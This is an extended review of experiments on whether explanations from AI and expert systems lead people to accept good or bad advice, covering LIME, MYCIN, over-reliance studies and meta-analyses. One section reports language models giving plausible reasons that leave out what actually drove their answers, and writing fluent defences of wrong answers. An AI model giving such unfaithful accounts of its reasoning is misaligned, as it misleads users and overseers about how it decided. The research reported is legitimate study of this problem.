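This experiment had no control group either. The same students answered the same questions twice, and some might have noticed the snow simply by looking again. Others may have taken the repeated question as a hint that something was wrong. These effects probably do not account for the whole change, since 13 more students mentioned the snow, which the explanations had highlighted. More seriously, the students never judged a good classifier. If LIME's explanations made people suspicious of every model, the results for trust would have looked the same.

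Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a case in which the Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME showed that it had responded to the fretboard. They did not test this explanation on anyone, but they argue that it should increase trust in the network because it shows that the mistake was reasonable. That may be a good reason to trust the network in general, but someone who had to act on this label would be worse off if the explanation persuaded them to accept it.

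### Film recommendations

Ribeiro and colleagues cite two older studies on acceptance. In one, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) measured how satisfied users of a film recommendation system were with different kinds of justification. According to Biran and McKeown's summary in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), users liked simple justifications best, such as the ratings that people with similar tastes had given the film, or the presence of a favourite actor. Justifications that reported the model's confidence, or showed a full graph of the similar users, scored lower than no justification.

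Biran and McKeown cite several later studies of recommender systems. Sinha and Swearingen (2002) found that users were much more satisfied with systems that gave some justification. Three other groups found that justifications based on an item's features worked better than those based on similar users. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which similar users' ratings worked well.

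Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people accept the right outputs. A viewer may be pleased to learn that a film stars her favourite actor, watch it for that reason and find it dull. The stakes in film recommendation are also low. A bad film wastes an evening, so by the inequality in the previous section, a recommendation is rarely worth checking carefully. The stakes are much higher for a doctor responding to a sepsis alert.

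### Camouflaged soldiers

The other study is closer to the safety problem. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer.

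*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes earlier experiments with slides of the same terrain. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half showed a soldier. The researchers told them that an automated aid scanned each slide for contrasts that suggested a person. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. After seeing the aid's answer, they could take as long as they liked to give their own.

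The students' estimated error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and this pattern held however accurate the aid was. Dzindolet and colleagues treat the first figure as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and conclude that misuse was more common. The figures may overstate both, because a student could have missed a well-hidden soldier for reasons unrelated to the aid.

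When students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, the result was the opposite. At the end of these experiments, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who had learned that the aid made far fewer mistakes than they did, 81% still chose their own answers. In one experiment, 23% of the students said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to the order of the answers, since a person who sees the aid's answer first can adopt it instead of thinking. That is plausible, but the experiments also measured different things, a decision on every slide in the first set and a single choice about payment in the second.

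The 2003 experiments added explanations. The students started out trusting the aid. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Suppose a student working alone would be right on 75% of the slides, but an explanation leads her to follow the aid every time. Her accuracy rises by 15 percentage points if the aid is 90% accurate and falls by 15 if it is 60% accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues correctly cited this study as evidence that explanations can increase acceptance, but they did not mention that some of the increase was unwarranted. Later experiments on over-reliance were designed to measure this problem.

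The explanation in this study also differed from LIME's because it told students why the aid might make mistakes in general, but not why it gave a particular answer for a slide. Students could not use it to identify wrong answers, except perhaps by looking for features of a slide that might confuse the aid. It may have mainly excused the aid's mistakes, so that students no longer saw them as a sign that the aid was useless.

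Explaining errors does not always raise trust. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of explanations for the large errors of a sales-forecasting model. People who saw the explanations agreed more strongly than a control group that they understood why the model made such errors, but the test found no difference between the groups in trust in the model or support for its use. Everyone had seen a graph of predicted and actual sales, so they already knew how large the errors were, and learning the causes may not have changed their view of whether the model was good enough.

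### Two surveys of the evidence and a stock-picking experiment

*Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017), the other work that advocates of explanation often cite, is an eight-page survey for a workshop on explainable AI, not an experiment. It divides research on machine learning into work on interpretable models and work on interpreting or justifying the predictions of models that people cannot read directly. LIME belongs to the second group. Biran and Cotton observe that models have become harder to interpret while taking on more tasks and more autonomous decisions, and they expect the need to justify those decisions to grow. They may well be right, but that would not show that justification makes people accept a system.

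A survey's evidence on acceptance is only as good as the studies it draws on. Biran's paper with McKeown from the same year also reviews the field, and its evidence about what users like comes mostly from recommender systems. It adds an experiment comparing people who saw a justification with people who did not. The LIME experiments did not include this comparison.

Biran and McKeown's method turns a model's weights into a short text. For a linear model, it calculates two quantities for each feature:

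effect = weight × the feature's value in this case

importance = weight × the feature's average value in cases of the predicted class

The method then compares the two. Suppose fever usually counts heavily towards a sepsis alert. Fever is "normal evidence" if the patient has a high temperature, and "missing evidence" if the alert goes off for a patient with a normal temperature. A feature that counts against the prediction is "counter-evidence". The program puts the main features into ready-made sentences and adds short definitions from Wikipedia. Biran and McKeown describe the result as an account of the evidence rather than the model, which makes it a kind of justification. But because it draws on the model's own weights, it is tied more closely to how the model works than Babic and colleagues' justifications need to be.

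To test the method, they trained a model to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next ten business days. They took its predictions for 487 large American companies in July 2016 and hid the companies' names. Thirty-three online workers with no special investment experience then decided whether to buy or avoid each stock. The workers saw the prediction alone or with a chart of the main features, a written explanation, or both. They gave 1,948 answers, and the two who made the most virtual money received a bonus.

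| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Said the information helped | 46% | 78% | 75% | 84% |
| Agreed with the model | 85% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Decisions that proved right | 24% | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| Stocks bought (calculated) | 22% | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| Right decisions if bought at random (calculated) | 34% | 38% | 37% | 39% |

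Biran and McKeown interpret these results to mean that agreement with the model fell because the justifications helped people recognise wrong predictions. If so, people became more satisfied with the system while accepting fewer of its outputs, contrary to the usual claim that explanations raise acceptance.

But the workers did badly in every condition, given that a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The calculated rows help to explain why. The paper reports the share of decisions that were right, the share of purchased stocks that rose, and the share of rising stocks that people bought. Together, these figures imply that about 79% of all the stocks rose in that fortnight. Someone who bought every stock would therefore have been right about 79% of the time, but the workers avoided most of them.

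With both kinds of justification, the share of right decisions was eight points higher than with the prediction alone. About five of those points came from buying more stocks while most prices were rising. The workers also chose somewhat better, scoring about seven points below random buying, compared with ten points below with the prediction alone. This is some evidence that justifications improved their judgement, but it is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

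The agreement rates are harder to interpret. Because the model predicted a rise for about half of the stocks, people who bought only 22% of all the stocks must have gone against the model at least 28% of the time, but the paper reports a disagreement rate of 15%. The fall in agreement is therefore weak evidence that the justifications made people more critical. The increase in satisfaction is clearer and matches the results from film recommendations.

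### Doctors, auditors and expert systems

The belief that explanations lead to acceptance is decades older than LIME. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and the choice of antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules specialists have helped to write. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the designers' retrospective chapter on the project, describes how its explanations developed. Edward Shortliffe, one of the designers, first added a command that displayed the current rule in code so that he could find errors. The team realised that showing the same rule in English would give a doctor part of the reason for the program's question. Later versions let the doctor type "WHY" repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to the program's main goal, or "HOW" to follow it down.

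In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, whose group at MIT had written a program for diagnosing acute kidney failure, published an essay on the limits of such programs. His own program made good decisions, but he argued that experts could use and improve a program directly only if it could explain itself in terms they understood. MYCIN's designers recall that it "seemed immediately intuitive" that doctors would need explanations to accept a program, but they had no experiment to support this.

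Almost ten years later, the designers surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The designers regard this as confirmation of their early intuition. The survey shows that doctors wanted explanations, and it gives some support to Miller's claim that doctors would not take advice they could not reason about. But because it measured only what doctors wanted, it cannot show whether they would refuse an accurate program without explanations, or use one that had them.

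The designers list acceptance and persuasion among their reasons for explanation, along with understanding, debugging and education. They argue that people who have followed a program's reasoning on several test cases and found it sensible will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases. More than thirty years later, Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggested showing users a selection of explained outputs. The designers also say that doctors, who are morally and legally responsible for their actions, must understand a program's advice and sometimes need persuading that it is right.

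MYCIN reasoned with rules, so it could display the rules it had actually used, an advantage over LIME, which uses a second model to approximate the first. But displaying the rules did not always explain the advice well, because MYCIN had no information about why most of them were true. For example, a rule might advise against tetracycline for young children without mentioning that the drug can discolour their teeth. A doctor who did not know this could see that MYCIN had followed the rule but could not tell whether the rule was a good one.

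Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested which kind of explanation people find convincing. They noted that, more than twenty years after Gorry's essay, there was still little empirical evidence that explanations affected users' confidence in expert systems or acceptance of their advice. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps that led to a conclusion, a justification giving the reasons behind those steps, and a strategy explanation describing the overall plan for solving the problem.

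Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to auditors, and that justifications changed their attitudes most. Of the early studies, this one most directly supports the claim about acceptance, because the participants were professionals judging advice in their own field. But it was small and used a simulated system in a laboratory. Ye and Johnson expected the result to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields it is also hardest to tell whether an explanation has persuaded people to accept good advice or bad.

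## Controlled experiments on advice with and without explanations

Researchers test whether explanations lead people to accept good advice, bad advice or both by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the same task. One group works without help, another sees a machine's advice, and a third sees the same advice with an explanation. The researchers include some wrong advice, either by choosing cases the model gets wrong or by making the advice up. They can then measure separately how often each advised group follows right and wrong advice.

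The group that sees advice alone matters because advice can help without any explanation. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly on their own, 80% with advice, and 80% with advice and an explanation. A researcher who compared only the first and last groups would credit the explanation with a gain that came entirely from the advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, identified another problem in eight earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations helping. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the people it advised. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with explained advice, while the AI scored 87%. Anything that made people defer to the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them judge its answers.

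### Explanations compared with advice alone

Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's co-inventor Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They gave 1,626 online workers one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw both plus an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by a researcher. For the test questions, it was a short argument that a researcher wrote based on a test-preparation book.

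The AI's advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations produced no measurable further gain. Workers judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Explanations produced no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, workers who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one point on its right answers makes up for a loss of five points on its wrong ones.

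On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. They also presented the case for a second answer whenever the AI had low confidence. Workers then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. On the law questions, which had four options, a worker who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one.

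In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for a given apartment. Some could also see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, while others saw the model as a black box.

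People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better, since they were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though its estimates were better than theirs on average. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Seeing a formula made people correct this mistake less.

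Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they missed the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. That experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

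weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ meaningfully between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box.

Asking people to decide first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants either decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did, but people tended to prefer the designs that protected them least.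 The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first can also make people cling to their own answers, as the camouflaged-soldier experiments suggested.

Vasconcelos and colleagues provided the clearest early case of explanations reducing over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments with 731 people, which tested their account of when people find it worth the effort to check an AI's advice. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, after a simulated AI suggested one and, in some conditions, drew the route. In mazes small enough to solve easily, the drawn route made little difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were slow to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance because people could quickly see if the route crossed a wall. Explanations that were harder to follow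 helped less, and a bigger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. These results support Fok and Weld's argument about verification, although few real decisions are as easy to check as a route through a maze.

### Empty and misleading explanations

Some explanations persuade people without making the advice easier to check. Eiband and colleagues (2019) had 30 people try a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. People reported similar levels of trust after real and placebic explanations. Each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

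Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that an explanation can be misleading even if it predicts a model's outputs well. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They then produced explanations that matched its decisions closely but mentioned only features correlated with race and gender, so readers could not tell how the model made its decisions. People with legal training trusted the model far more when they saw these explanations than when they saw ones that revealed its use of race and gender. In the wolf and husky experiment, by contrast, LIME's explanations exposed a bad model and reduced trust in it.

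### Reasons, sources and contradictions in language models' answers

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of these reasons on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each one, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

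| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct final answers (calculated) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct final answers if Theta were right 90% of the time (calculated) | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw neither, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong and the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

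Whether an explanation is worth adding depends on how accurate the system is. The last row of the table assumes that people would agree with a better model at the same rates. If so, adding an explanation to the sources would raise overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, and lower it otherwise. But a person who accepted every answer from a 90% accurate model would score 90%, well above any of the four groups. So an explanation could raise people's scores simply by making them disagree less.

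Explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity too early. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, but only 28% did if they saw an explanation.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. However, only three explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not insert them at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

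People clicked on a source link in only 26% of the cases where Theta provided any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. The people who chose to click may have been more careful to begin with, so this difference does not measure the effect of reading a source.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. In the experiment, 208 online participants assessed eight factual claims, and half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the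 AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither.

Participants followed 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they relied on it. People who saw explanations still found them helpful, but they read less of the evidence. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some participants used the explanations to check the AI, and one reported spotting errors in its logic.

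This is evidence against treating an explanation as a reason to rely on a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the experiment in full. Warren and colleagues cannot say how much the documents helped, because every group had them. They planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small effect of explanations. Participants used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation and 36% when they saw none. Kim and colleagues found a difference of similar size for wrong answers.

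The positive correlation between trust and reliance described earlier comes from all 208 participants, but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups had similar levels of trust and reliance, so the results can hardly both be correct. The paper may contain a sign error.

In a pilot study for the same experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people consider the AI's verdict. Evidence that is easy to read protects people from bad advice, but someone who reads all of it may no longer need the advice.

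### Whether a language model's reasons are its own

Kim and colleagues' materials show why a language model's reasons are poor evidence of how it reached an answer. To create the materials, the researchers gave ChatGPT both right and wrong answers, told it each one was correct, and asked it why. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph each time, and only three of the twelve paragraphs defending wrong answers contradicted themselves.

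Models' explanations also leave out influences on their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models trained to reason at length before answering. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may differ, but these results show that a detailed account of a model's reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

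Many users don't know that a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, nine took its responses to be at least partly such a description. Step-by-step calculations and citations encouraged this belief. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected it, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". A doctoral thesis warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails.

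An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. If a model says that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, a reader can look up both figures and do the division, even if the model got its answer another way. But if the reader wants to know whether the model will be reliable on the next question, or whether it used someone's race in reaching its answer, the explanation has to be faithful.

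Many of the experiments in this section tested explanations that could not have been faithful. Bansal and colleagues' law arguments came from a researcher, and some other experiments used simulated advisers that had no reasoning to describe. These experiments therefore show how people respond to a plausible justification, and their results might not apply to an accurate description of how a system works.

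### Choosing when and what to explain

If explanations make people more willing to accept advice, it might help to show explanations only to people who are too sceptical. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

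Doctors' trust strongly predicted whether they accepted the AI's diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When the AI was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI explain its advice only when a person's trust was 4 or below. In those cases, under-reliance fell by 13–31% compared with people who never saw explanations, and final answers became more accurate. Showing explanations every time did not work as well and reduced the doctors' overall accuracy. When trust was above 8, showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance in the science task.

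These results are promising but come from small groups of 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. People also had to wait 15 seconds before responding to advice with a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit could have come from the delay. The method also requires knowing how much someone trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately infer this from people's behaviour, so a real system might have to keep asking users.

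The content of the explanation may also matter. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AIs' suggestions. Choosing the better AI answer every time would have scored 78%, so the players also contributed to the final score.

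Teams replaced a wrong answer with a right one 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues in the question. In one round, the players switched to a correct answer because they trusted one AI's "citation more". But people also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, while the best signs of a correct answer were that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and no team saw the AIs' answers without explanations. As they acknowledge, an AI may give better explanations for easier questions. An annotator found that players cited an explanation as their reason for 4% of revised answers, and agreement between the AIs for 55%.

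In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help, and assigned types of explanation at random. Some people saw a score for how much each feature had mattered to the AI's prediction. Others saw a counterfactual, which describes how the house would have to differ for the AI to give a different prediction. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a floor area of 120 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 110 to 130. A control group saw the prediction with no explanation.

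Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than the control group, which saw no explanations. They also more often let the AI predict a price instead of estimating it themselves, which was usually wise because people made larger errors on their own. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, every group relied on the AI most of the time, and the difference in how often they did so disappeared. Röber and colleagues call interval explanations clearly superior, but they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so it is uncertain whether interval counterfactuals are better than the other two.

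### Cars, robots and drones

In most of these experiments, nothing happened if a person ignored the machine, but the user of a system that acts by itself has to decide whether to intervene, often within seconds.

Koo and colleagues (2015) put people in a driving simulator with a car that could brake automatically, and varied what it said just before braking. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only why ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked this message most. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Unlike most explanations in this section, "Obstacle ahead" describes something on the road that the driver can check by looking up.

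The timing of an explanation can affect trust. In a simulator experiment with 32 people, Du and colleagues (2019) found that drivers trusted an automated car more, and preferred it, when it explained its actions beforehand. Explanations did not change their anxiety or mental workload. The experiment supports the claim that explanations can increase acceptance of a system that acts on its own. The researchers did not measure whether drivers became better at noticing when the car was wrong.

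Mistakes in explanations can reduce trust in a system that is working well. Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car sometimes explained its actions incorrectly. People rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. In the bail experiment, misleading explanations increased trust because they sounded right. People may judge a system partly by how sensible its explanations seem, regardless of how well it works.

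*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals, and preferences. Such an agent can explain an action faithfully by listing the factors that led to it, but the list may be long. Suppose a robot uses its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. If someone asks why it took its own card, it would list six factors, including that a colleague was out of her office and that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it can give what Winikoff calls a contrastive answer, with just two factors: it had a card, and it preferred to use its own.

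Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations on 104 people, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. He had excluded 27 people for inconsistent answers about trust after they had read the scenarios, which could have made the groups less comparable. He also cites Omeiza and colleagues' study of automated vehicles, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding but did help them decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

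A good track record can sometimes substitute for an explanation. In another part of Gor and colleagues' trivia contest, AI partners could answer without approval, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. One AI was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, and usually acted too late.

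### Short sessions and low stakes

Most participants in these experiments had little reason to check carefully. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 regardless of their answers, so *L* in the earlier inequality was close to zero, and ignoring the links was a sensible way to save time. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus of five cents for each correct review, about 11 seconds' pay at the experiment's average hourly rate, with more for high overall scores. A doctor who could harm a patient has far more reason to check, but may also have less time.

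Being watched also changes behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, with a researcher observing, people clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. It is hard to know which figure is closer to what people do at work.

The advice was also wrong unusually often. Theta and the fact-checker in Warren and colleagues' study were each wrong half the time, which makes over-reliance easier to measure but gives people good reason to be suspicious. People may stop looking for mistakes when a system makes only one in a thousand cases, and an experiment with eight questions cannot reproduce that.

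Most sessions lasted less than half an hour, so they measured people's first reactions to a system. The trivia players had longer and saw the results of their decisions. When their AI partners disagreed and one was right, the players picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. Experience might similarly teach people to ignore empty explanations, or to stop reading explanations altogether. Field studies, such as DeStefano and colleagues' work with a retailer's employees, can follow people for longer and in jobs where their decisions have consequences.

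## What meta-analyses of the experiments find

The experiments on explanations gave mixed results, and many were too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually larger. Because experiments measure outcomes on different scales, researchers first convert the results to a common scale.

Hedges' *g* is a common scale for comparing two groups:

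*g* = *J* × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation of individual scores

*J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If people given explanations get 73% of answers right, people without them get 70%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

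A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

Heterogeneity is the extent to which the true effect differs between experiments. The usual measure, *I*², is the percentage of the variation in results that is not due to chance differences between samples. If *I*² is high, the average effect may be a poor estimate of the effect in any particular experiment.

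### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. People tend to trust a system more when it is more explainable, but explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. *I*² was 78%, so the relationship probably differs a lot from one study to another.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. The other 30 used interviews or observation, although Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies. Most of the evidence therefore concerns what people said about a system, and at most a third of the studies could have recorded whether people acted on its outputs.

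### Explanations and correct answers

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of help with decisions that could be right or wrong. Haag compared people who received advice with an explanation to people who had no help, and to people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation.

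| | Explained advice compared with no help | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Average effect (*g*) | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| *I*² | 86% | 50% |
| *g* in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| *g* in studies with some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| *g* in studies with a high risk of bias | no such studies | 0.28 |

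If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation would add about five correct answers per 100 compared with no help, but only about one compared with advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

Even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result, such as not saying how people were assigned to groups. The gains from adding explanations were largest in the four high-risk studies. When those studies were excluded, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Comparisons with people who had no help did not show this pattern.

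*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, used 14 papers and also found that explanations added 0.09, but the confidence interval just included zero. The additional papers in the later version made the estimate more precise without changing it. High-risk studies reported the largest gains in both versions, but the middle group went from −0.02 in the earlier version to 0.11 in the later one, so the steady rise in the table may be partly chance.

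The results for different types of explanation were less stable. In the 2024 version, explanations that listed the important features did worst, at 0.06, behind counterfactuals at 0.17 and similar examples at 0.18. In the 2026 version, feature lists did best, at 0.11, and counterfactuals did worst, at −0.02. The differences between types were not statistically significant in either version, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing one type over another.

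### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Advice from a machine can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the machine's own, as happened to users A and B in the earlier example. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this pattern in 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together.

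People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended strongly on which was better. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When asked to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

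The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 of the 370 results and was not significantly different from zero.

Explanations made little difference. On average, people working with an AI fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. These averages come from different experiments with different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than Haag's comparisons of groups within the same experiment. Both analyses also include Bansal and colleagues' work on reviews and law questions, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

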